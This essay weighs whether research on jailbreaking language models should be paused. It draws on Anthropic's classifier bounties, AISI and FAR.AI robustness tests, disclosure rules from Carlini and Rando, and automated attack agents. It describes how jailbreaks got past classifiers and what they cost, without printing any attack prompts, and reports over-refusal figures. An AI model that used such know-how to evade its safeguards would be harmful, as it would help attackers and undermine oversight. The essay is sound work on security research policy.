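According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time (about 80 years on one processor) on an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Outsiders still found jailbreaks that the search had missed. The security vendor Penligent, describing OpenAI's own safety documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. Lack of effort is a poor explanation for this. The claim about developers is more convincing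 if it is about blind spots, since even a very large internal search can miss things that other people find.

### Paying people to break Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of attacks leading to a better defence. For the first round of testing, the company received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions.

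Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six at that level. One report looked like a complete success until the team traced it to a programming error that let the system briefly keep sending text after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have exposed that error.

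This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

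The fall from 86% to 4.4% was measured on a fixed set of attacks, and the 183 testers had worked on a different version. As a precaution, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, including some entirely new ones. But the test included no attacker that could change its approach after an attempt failed.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and let anyone attack it. Anthropic's public account of the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

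The conditions helped the attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have repaired them or investigated the users who kept triggering them.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks in the first round, since a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with their most successful tester, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps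 would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting all ten.

The calculation depends on the assumption that an attacker's success at each step is independent of success at the others, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A jailbreak that works at one step may well work at the next, and an attacker with some training may need help with only two or three steps. Willison's objection is therefore fair for skilled attackers, but Anthropic's measure suits novices, the group the company worries about most.

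Anthropic kept attacking its own system and found two broad kinds of attack that could still get through, partly because one classifier read the request and another read the answer, so neither assessed the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each answer alongside the request. Testers then found serious flaws less than half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

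To reduce the computation needed, the team added a lightweight first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, this check is a *probe*, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces internally while it writes. The table shows how the design changed. A serious flaw here means a jailbreak that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

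| Design | Serious flaws | Attack queries | Flaws per million queries | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

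Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. This version also clearly needs less computation. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The paper also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, in the paper's own measurement of the earlier version, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

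The gain in security is harder to establish. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 queries to the final version. If that version were as weak as the earlier design, and flaws turned up at random, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds. The three newer designs together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate, which is better evidence that the redesign worked.

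The redesigned system could still be broken. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), released the month after the redesign, reports an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and a GPT-5 classifier.

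### Whether the attacks had to be public

Most of the attacks that improved these classifiers were private. Anthropic chose the bounty participants, and its own further testing found the flaws that led to the redesign. AISI, its American counterpart and FAR.AI attacked various versions by arrangement. Banning attack research would have stopped all of this work, though most of it could probably have continued under a ban on publishing attacks.

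Private testing can also start before a system is on sale, when a flaw cannot yet hurt anybody. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet deployed, in an invitation-only programme. The first bounty was also cheap for a large AI company, at about $20 an hour, but a university group or a small developer would find it harder to attract 183 skilled attackers.

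Public research did contribute something. Sharma and colleagues used known jailbreak techniques to generate training data, and took some of their test attacks from published papers. None of the bounty's successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks that worked on models without classifiers. Training on published attacks may have taught the classifiers to block these jailbreaks, although they might have blocked them without it. Anthropic also began asking people to report universal jailbreaks related to biological threats that they saw on social media, so a public post can lead to a fix even if its author never contacts the company.

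Nobody knows how well the classifiers would have worked without that public material, because Anthropic did not train a version without it. The record suggests that old published attacks were useful as raw material, but that the discoveries that forced a redesign came from people working on Anthropic's system under its rules. Waiting a few months to publish a new jailbreak would have done this project little harm.

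The case for publication is stronger when other people have to decide whether to trust a defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping their results secret would have been more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would have kept relying on defences that only appeared to work. This is convincing for the 12 defences they broke, since privately emailing the inventors would not have warned people who had adopted the methods from the original papers, but it is less convincing for a jailbreak of one company's product.

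Outsiders also have trouble checking repairs made in private. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. In response, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version, so the public has to take it on trust that the updates worked.

Attacks can be useful to defenders partly because they stay secret. The testing company Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, but its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. If developers could train on the questions, the scores would improve even if the safeguards did not. Publishing the scores but not the attacks lets customers compare products without giving anyone a ready-made jailbreak.

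### The complaint that defence has stalled

Eykholt and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Stony Brook University, object that the promised improvements have mostly not arrived. They write that after a decade of research, academics have become very good at devising attacks, while progress on defences has stalled. Additional training remains almost the only thing that helps. If attacks reliably led to better defences, ten years of attacks should have produced more defences that work.

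Eykholt and colleagues attribute this to the field's different standards for attacks and defences. Reviewers expect a new defence to be almost perfect, even against future attacks and an attacker with unlimited access to the model, but they let attack papers make very generous assumptions. For example, one paper from 2023 describes how a hospital worker might hide improper access to patient records from an AI system that looks for it. Even an attacker with only partial knowledge of the access log would need to know of about 24,700 accesses in a week. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140 in that time.

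Eykholt and colleagues also think researchers have been wrong to focus on the model instead of defending the whole system around it. All 31 defences in a well-known IBM toolkit either change the model or filter its inputs. Companies surround a model with other protections, and can notice when one user sends thousands of strange queries. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to count a defence as useful if it slows an attacker down and gives people time to react.

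Eykholt and colleagues disagree here with Nasr and colleagues, who want tests to assume an even stronger attacker. Who is right depends on the system. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot and try thousands of wordings, so it is realistic to assume a determined adaptive attacker there, but strange to assume one for a hospital's internal monitoring software. Neither position supports a halt to attack research. Eykholt and colleagues' criticism is a reason to demand more realistic attacks, and Constitutional Classifiers implement part of their advice by adding separate monitors around the model.

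The complaint is still partly justified in 2026. Years of attack research have not put an end to jailbreaks, and Anthropic acknowledges, in its account of the new classifiers, that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. OpenAI fixed the particular jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but Penligent notes that AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The best systems have improved a great deal when judged by a fairer measure, how much work a jailbreak takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than 7 hours in the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. They used an already public attack on the older system but had to invent one for the newer system, presumably because the public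 ones no longer worked.

Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and expert hours are a rough measure, as Davies, who leads this work at AISI, acknowledges. The figures also cover one of the most heavily defended subjects. On one model, Davies's team needed about 5 hours to get past the defences against biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

That contrast helps show what caused the improvement. If models were becoming harder to jailbreak simply because they were becoming more intelligent, the protection should extend to every subject. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. It credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards and to companies' greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.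 This is the best evidence that attacks lead to better defences, though AISI is judging a process it takes part in.

Attackers have improved too. Davies says that each time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and that defenders are "a long way from cracking it". So the improvements hold against the particular attacks that prompted them, but not against attacks in general. They can still be worth having. AISI points out that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the day when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

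More recent figures show that the leading systems are still far from secure. In November 2026 Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards against chemical misuse on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Fifty attempts take little time, but a company that watches for repeated failures could close the account well before then.

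The gap between developers is wider still. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July post from FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It also published a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products. A developer that falls short of it could become much more secure by copying its competitors, without waiting for anyone to discover another attack.

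## Whether a deployed system can ever count as secure

Pausing research on attacks until deployed systems are secure requires a way to tell when they are. "Secure" could mean that no attack on a system exists, that nobody knows of one, or that attacking it is not worth the attacker's money and effort. The pause could last for ever or end immediately, depending on which meaning its supporters choose.

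### No attack exists

No language model is known to meet this standard. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Anthropic also thinks that full robustness is probably impossible. Pausing research until systems meet this standard would therefore amount to a permanent ban.

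Even if a perfectly secure model existed, testing could not prove it. A tester who fails to break a model has shown only that their methods did not work in the time available. The set of deployed systems also keeps changing, and good results for one model do not automatically apply to the next. Less than five months after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, AISI was reporting on two newer OpenAI models.

### No known attack

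This standard is much easier to meet, especially for a developer that does not look for attacks. The bookshop could forbid customers to probe its assistant, cancel its own tests and declare the assistant secure. A halt to attack research would have the same effect across the industry. If nobody searched for attacks, nobody would report any, and the pause could end even if no system had improved. Criminals might still find attacks, but they would have no reason to announce them.

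Fixing every known attack may not make a system secure, as tests of GPT-5.6 show. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and tested it on a public collection of hacking tasks. With the safeguards' blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10.0%, and after further repairs it completed none. Those repairs dealt with the worst attack OpenAI's own search had found, but AISI still found others in every round of its testing.

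A stricter version of this standard would require skilled people to search for attacks for months before anyone could say that none was known, but that search would itself be attack research.

### Attacks cost more than they are worth

People judge most physical security by whether defeating it is worth the trouble. A bicycle lock is good enough if cutting it is more trouble than the bicycle is worth. OpenAI similarly aims for its safeguards to make finding a universal jailbreak take "considerable time and effort". The company worries less about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed a new jailbreak, the attacker's work would increase steeply.

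For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines the building blocks of known jailbreaks. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. For the two strongest models, the cost was above $14,000.

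Whether $14,000 is enough to deter an attack depends on the attacker. It would probably stop a teenager who wants to show off. But one of the disasters OpenAI plans for is a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking, and $14,000 is a minor expense for somebody attempting that. That attacker would still have to carry out the rest of the crime without OpenAI closing the account. Supporters of a pause would therefore have to say which attackers a system must withstand before it counts as secure.

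The value of a successful attack also rises as models improve. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the skills those safeguards are meant to restrict, not how well the safeguards work. A criminal has more to gain from jailbreaking a model with these skills, and safeguards that were adequate for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be adequate for its successors.

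This standard gives supporters of a pause a good argument against early publication. FAR.AI's price is the cost of finding a jailbreak, which somebody has to pay only once. If that person posts the jailbreak online, everyone else can use it for free until the developer fixes the system. Publishing a universal jailbreak before the fix therefore makes the system less secure by this measure. But the same reasoning does not support halting the research, because nobody can estimate the price without trying to break the system.

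Attackers can also choose the least secure model that is good enough for their purpose. Davies reports that his team at AISI needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some developers and about five hours for others. If a pause had to last until every deployed system was hard to break, its length would depend on the most careless developer.

### Why robustness is hard to measure

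Testers have to agree on what counts as a successful attack before they can say what an attack costs. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that language models have made success much harder to define. In image recognition, a researcher could limit the attack precisely, for example by changing no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and then check whether the system mislabelled the picture. Researchers have largely failed to build systems that resist even these attacks.

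A chatbot's rules are far vaguer, because "harmful" has no formal definition. If a user types a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it, the answer may be harmful text but reveals nothing new. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type. For some image systems, mathematicians can prove that no change to the image below a certain size will alter the answer. Rando and colleagues see little hope of comparable proofs for language models, because nobody can state precisely what to prove.

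Grading the answers causes more trouble. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, which exaggerates the danger. Judges can also understate the danger, because an attack that confuses the model may also confuse the judge, which then marks a harmful answer as harmless. In the extreme case, a developer uses the same judge as both safeguard and grader. If the bookshop's classifier also graded the bookshop's tests, it would miss the same spoilers both times, and the system would get a perfect score. Testers must also check that the model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything would pass any safety test.

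Developers also change their products without announcing it. Rando and colleagues accept that quick repairs protect users, but point out that a researcher who repeats an old test may be testing a different system. Unannounced changes would complicate a pause too, because outsiders could not be sure that the system in use was still the one that had met the standard.

Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress. Part of their argument has weakened since February 2025. They wrote that automated searches did worse than human experts and tended to produce gibberish, but automated attacks have since broken Anthropic's classifiers, and FAR.AI's toolkit found hundreds of jailbreaks for the weakest models. Measuring how much time or money an attack takes also avoids some of the difficulty, because it does not require a list of every possible attack.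 The result still depends heavily on who the testers are and what the developer lets them see.

The two outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate this. AISI found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. These seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact, and some worked on long tasks that the model carried out by itself. But the model withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests, published later the same month.

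These results are compatible, since GPT-5.6 Sol may be expensive for an amateur to break but quick for an expert with inside knowledge. OpenAI had shown AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and whether each attempt had set off a classifier. Real attackers see none of this. Before launching the model, OpenAI also worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported. FAR.AI's price is for an attacker who makes little effort. On some models, expert adjustments led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

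Based on internal and external testing, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had added classifiers for GPT-5.6, and for Astra it put more work into training the model itself. This is probably a real improvement, but FAR.AI fairly points out that being more robust than an earlier version does not make a model secure.

### A fixed threshold and licensed testers

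A supporter of a pause can reply that only some people need to attack these systems. A government could license a small group of testers and set a fixed threshold, such as no universal jailbreak after 200 hours of expert work. Everyone else would stop attacking a system until it met that threshold.

This arrangement would allow the testing needed to tell when a pause could end, and parts of it already exist. OpenAI gave four private companies, in addition to AISI, access to GPT-5.6 for more than a month before launch. An Illinois law that takes effect in 2028 will require large AI developers to have annual independent safety audits, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy. Licensed testers may also find flaws that outsiders would miss, because a developer can show them how its safeguards work without revealing this to criminals.

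The main weakness is that a small group of testers can miss flaws. OpenAI fixed everything the four companies found before it launched GPT-5.6. If those companies had been the only licensed testers, the model might well have passed, even though AISI expected further testing to turn up more jailbreaks. Outsiders would also have to trust the result. *Policy Pulse* points out that AISI had privileged access to GPT-5.6, while CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, did not.

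A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as attackers improve and models become more worth attacking. Developers may learn to pass the test without making their systems much more secure. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks out of its leaderboard tests, and it describes a good result as "not a certificate of safety". A government could reduce some of these problems by raising the threshold and changing the testers regularly. That would make licensing the most workable form of a pause, but licensing would restrict who may do attack research without stopping it, and whatever the excluded researchers would have found would be lost.

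### Carlini's scale

Another approach is to ask whether each flaw can be repaired, without waiting for the whole system to become secure. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, places flaws on a scale from patchable to unpatchable. A bug in a website is at the patchable end, because the owner can repair it for every visitor at once. A break in AES, a widely used encryption method, is at the other end. Engineers could switch to a new method, but anyone who had already downloaded AES-encrypted files could still use the break to read them.

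Carlini's rule is that the easier a flaw is to patch, the more time its finder should give the owner before publishing. If nobody can repair the flaw, the finder should publish soon, because waiting only allows more people to start relying on something broken. This is nearly the opposite of a strict rule to publish only after a fix. Carlini's rule depends on users being able to protect themselves, which was the deciding factor in favour of publishing a flaw with no fix in the earlier worked calculation.

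Carlini says he has applied the rule to his own discoveries. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract some of ChatGPT's training data, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the flaw, because the company could change the service. He normally publishes attacks of this kind immediately, because a delay might lead someone else to train a model on private data and release it.

He also gave OpenAI time to block a method of copying part of a model through its paid service. A week after he published, another group released the same attack, which it had found independently. This is only one case, but it suggests that others can quickly rediscover an attack on an AI system.

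Some discoveries involve both a flaw that can be patched and a more general one. For Carlini's first research paper, he and his adviser found that more than half of the Chrome extensions they studied were open to attack. They told the developers and let them repair those flaws, then published the paper because other developers were likely to make the same mistakes.

### The dispute over Glaze

Carlini wrote his post in response to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago whose research group had developed Glaze. Artists use Glaze to subtly alter their pictures before putting them online. The changes are meant to spoil any AI model trained on the pictures. Carlini helped write a paper showing that the protection could be removed. He sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but he did not wait for a fix.

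His reason was that artists cannot change the copies of a picture that other people have already saved. An improved version of Glaze would protect only new pictures, and each day the attack went unpublished, more artists might come to rely on the broken version. He therefore considers it "strictly better" to publish such an attack as early as possible.

Zhao criticised Carlini on a public chat server with 15,000 members, saying, by Carlini's account, that he did not care about people or about improving security. Carlini partly concedes the point about motives, writing that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles. But he says he tries to limit the harm his work may do, and that somebody has to show what is broken before anyone can fix it. Knowing his motives is not enough to judge whether he was right to publish.

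A better argument against Carlini is that publishing the attack may have harmed artists whose pictures were already online. He treats the damage to those pictures as done, but a person who had saved thousands of protected pictures still needed a way to remove the protection, and the paper provided one. Carlini says the attack is quite simple, so that person might have found it anyway. If not, publication exposed older pictures to protect newer ones. This could still be the right choice, especially for a new tool that many more artists are about to adopt. But some artists may be worse off, so "strictly better" is too strong.

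### Applying the rule to jailbreaks

When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can usually patch a particular jailbreak but often can't fix the underlying weakness, as AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests. Carlini's handling of the browser extensions is a reasonable precedent. A researcher would report the jailbreak, give the developer time to block it, and then publish what others could learn about the underlying weakness.

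The rule works less well when the developer cannot fix the jailbreak. Carlini would favour publishing such a flaw immediately, but his reason mostly applies to people who can stop using the broken system. An artist who learns that Glaze has failed can stop relying on it, but the victims of a jailbroken model usually cannot opt out. A public warning helps them less, and the details may help the next attacker.

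One of Carlini's own cases supports this objection. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that could have let him withdraw other students from their courses or from the university. The flaw could be patched in principle, but the system's builders had left long before, and he thought a repair would take a long time. He said nothing publicly for four years. Publishing the flaw would have let any reader exploit it immediately, students had no choice about using the system, and no other university was likely to adopt something so old.

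Even Carlini, then, considers both whether a flaw can be patched and whether the people who hear about it can reduce the harm. Businesses, hosting companies and other developers can often reduce the harm from a jailbreak. They have good reason to want an early warning that a model is easy to break, but most don't need the exact wording of the jailbreak.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it considers a rival to the top American models at coding. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% of requests that used one simple technique. Anyone who tested only direct requests would have thought the model very well protected.

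Because the model is open-weight, this flaw is close to the unpatchable end of Carlini's scale, so his rule favours prompt publication. FAR.AI published its findings within three weeks of reports of the release. The potential victims of an attack still cannot opt out. But the technique was so simple that attackers would probably have found it before long even if FAR.AI had kept it secret, and publication could warn businesses that were still deciding whether to adopt the model.

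*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also removed hacking data before releasing the model, a protection that does not depend on refusals. If a model has never learned a skill, no jailbreak can unlock it, so this protection could work even when the safeguards fail. FAR.AI nevertheless obtained harmful answers in every field it tested, including cyberattacks. Removing the data may still have helped, because an answer can break the rules without being much help to a skilled attacker.

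Tests of the previous model, Kimi K3, show why this distinction matters. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards were too weak to stop it from helping develop tools for exploiting software flaws. But it had less to offer a criminal than the most capable American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while they reached 28.5.

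Removing a skill doesn't fully solve the problem either, because anyone who has downloaded the model can try to train the skill back in. Rando and colleagues note that attackers who can change both the model and the request have already broken many defences designed to resist such retraining. Moonshot can apply what it learns to its next model, but it cannot recall the copies of K3.1 Pro that people already have. A pause on attack research until every deployed system is secure would therefore have to last until people stopped using those copies.

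## New kinds of vulnerability and variations on known ones

A researcher can decide against a project without first settling whether any deployed system is secure. The clearest call for such restraint from inside the field is *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post in which Rando asks researchers to avoid new jailbreaks by default. Rando specialises in attacks on AI systems and now works at Anthropic. He objects to most jailbreak papers because they look the same and readers learn very little from them, and he barely discusses danger.

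Rando compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams tried to beat the previous best score. The first jailbreak papers reported real discoveries, for example that rewording a request could get past a model's training to refuse it, and that an attack developed on one model could work on others. Since then, he argues, academics have mostly competed for slightly higher success rates. He sees jailbreaks as tools for testing safeguards, and points out that researchers still test models with the original version of one well-known automated attack rather than its slightly improved successors.

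### What makes a jailbreak paper worth writing

Rando wants main conferences to hold jailbreak papers to three standards:

- A paper should find a flaw in a model or defence that somebody claims is robust, using requests that the developer's own rules forbid.
- It should not rework a known flaw. If a developer blocks an attack and a small change gets past the block, the result adds little, because researchers already know that such blocks leave the underlying weakness in place.
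- It should explore new kinds of system, such as agents or models that handle pictures as well as text.

Few papers could do all of this at once. The sensible reading is that a paper needs either a target with a reputation for robustness or a new kind of target, and that a variation on a known flaw alone is not enough.

Rando treats the history of the buffer overflow, a flaw in ordinary software, as a model for the field. A buffer is a block of memory with a fixed size, and *How Security Flaws Work* explains that an overflow happens when a program writes or reads more data than the buffer can hold. The excess can overwrite neighbouring memory, which may let an attacker take control of the program. Rando writes that after a famous 1996 article on exploiting these flaws, the influential work introduced new classes of exploit and new defences, and researchers did not produce hundreds of papers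 on more examples of the same flaw.

One new class of exploit reused code already on the victim's computer, so it could get around defences that worked by blocking code the attacker had brought in. Another defence was the stack canary, a value placed next to the buffer so that the program can detect when an overflow has changed it. Lettieri (2023), in *Stack Canaries*, explains that defences of this type are built on the assumption that programs will always contain unknown bugs, and are meant to limit the damage.

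The comparison is good but incomplete. People kept finding individual overflows, and developers needed to hear about each one to fix it. Those findings belonged in bug reports, so the history supports reporting a routine jailbreak to the developer rather than writing a paper about it, though this works only if the developer reads its reports. But engineers understood exactly why overflows happened, so another example taught them nothing new about the cause. Nobody understands as clearly why trained refusals fail, so a collection of variations might still help explain it.

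### Three invented papers

Suppose a team adjusts a known way of disguising requests and raises its success rate on an ordinary chatbot from 50% to 55%. Rando gives such a 5% gain as his example of what researchers should stop writing about. The gain may not be real. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that if 75 out of 150 test requests succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. When they ran one attack on one model with slightly different set-ups, each of which a careful researcher might choose, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

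To distinguish 55% from 50% with the usual statistical confidence, the team would need at least about 760 requests for each version of the attack. Running both versions on the same requests would reduce that number, but common test sets contain only 100 to 500. Researchers also have an incentive to report a gain. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, suspect that developers usually exaggerate substantially how well their jailbreaks work.

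Suppose a defence's inventors report that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, and a second team then breaks it with an adaptive attack that succeeds most of the time. The second team's paper meets Rando's standards even if every technique in it is old, because readers learn that they can't rely on the defence. The study described earlier that broke 12 recent defences is a real example.

A third team studies a new kind of system, shopping assistants that bargain with other companies' assistants. It finds that one assistant can persuade another to reveal the highest price its customer would pay. Rando would probably welcome this paper, since nobody knew whether safeguards built for chatbots would work in a negotiation. A follow-up that found the same weakness in a rival's shopping assistant would add much less.

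In the 2026 version of their paper on why robustness is hard to measure, now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for attack research: studying real security flaws and advancing scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason and reviewers to judge it accordingly. An attack on a real product can be worth showing if the possible harm is clear and immediate. Work meant to advance science should take on a narrower problem that researchers can define and measure. The 5% paper serves neither purpose, because the chatbot was already known to be breakable and the gain is too small to measure.

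Papers like that one are probably common, but no reliable count of jailbreak papers per year seems to exist. Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* listed 985 research findings in September 2026. That total is cumulative and includes other kinds of attack, so it shows only that the literature is large.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026) provides better evidence that the literature is repetitive. Dabas and colleagues broke down the attacks in 32 papers, published over two years, into their component techniques. They could then explain attacks they had not yet analysed largely as combinations of techniques from earlier ones. This supports Rando's impression but makes his standards harder to apply. If almost every jailbreak recombines old techniques, a reviewer has to decide how unfamiliar a combination must be to count as new.

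### Objections from colleagues

One of several objections Rando records in his post is that people cannot easily judge the value of their own work in advance, and tend to believe that theirs is the paper worth writing. Rando agrees, and suggests consulting outsiders while planning a project, but he still thinks that appeals like his encourage people to reflect. This may be optimistic, since a researcher who already doubts a project might drop it, but a confident one will carry on. Reviewers could apply the standards more evenly, but they see a paper only when the work is finished, and its authors can still post it online if the conference rejects it.

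Other colleagues say that small projects bring people into the field and build knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer people to work on problems where they are more likely to make a difference. A student can also learn the methods by reproducing a known attack without presenting the result as a discovery.

The study by Dabas and colleagues gives both sides some support. When they trained models on varied combinations of the components they had extracted from published papers, the models became substantially better at resisting unfamiliar attacks and still seldom refused harmless requests. Even modest papers may therefore have had some value collectively. But the range of components mattered as well as the number of examples, so a paper that contributes a new component probably helps defenders more than one that reuses an old one.

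Some people also object that systems are becoming more robust, so the research must be working. Rando agrees that systems are harder to break in practice, but attributes this mostly to the extra layers that companies build around closed systems. He says these layers protect users but also make it harder for outsiders to evaluate the systems and understand their weaknesses.

Rando and colleagues add that typical attacks may fail more often, but that the worst case, in which a determined attacker finds something that works, has "barely improved". That now looks too pessimistic for the best-defended systems, because AISI's experts needed much longer to break the newer of the two leading systems they compared. They still broke it, so worst-case robustness remains unsolved, as Rando and colleagues claim.

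### Novelty and danger

Rando's rule would do little to prevent misuse, because it discourages many of the less dangerous papers while permitting some of the most dangerous. The small variations he wants researchers to skip usually give attackers little help, since the methods behind them are already public. Finding a new kind of vulnerability contributes more to science, but it also helps attackers more because developers have not prepared for it.

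Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, nearly recommend the opposite. They conclude from real conversations that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become, while defences continue to improve. They warn that academics could upset this balance by publishing attacks more sophisticated than those already in use. Some of the papers Rando considers most worthwhile would contain such attacks.

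Old jailbreaks can be dangerous too. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker without expertise could use a simple automated procedure to pick effective jailbreaks from the many already known. Neither Rando's rule nor a ban on sophisticated new attacks would make these known jailbreaks unavailable.

A funder could still use Rando's standards to choose projects, as long as somebody considers the danger separately. The study of shopping assistants would be well worth funding, but it would also be the one that most needed discussing with the companies concerned before publication.

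### When AI agents look for attacks

*Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that AI agents given a library of published attack methods produced stronger ones, mostly by recombining and tuning those methods.

This strengthens Rando's case against small variations. If an agent can do the work behind the 5% paper, a human team that does it by hand contributes even less. Panfilov and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new attack to compare it with older attacks tuned by an agent, or to tune their own in the same way. Otherwise the new method can look more original than it is. Reviewers could test novelty by checking whether an agent can match a paper's result by adjusting published methods, and treat the paper as a variation if it can.

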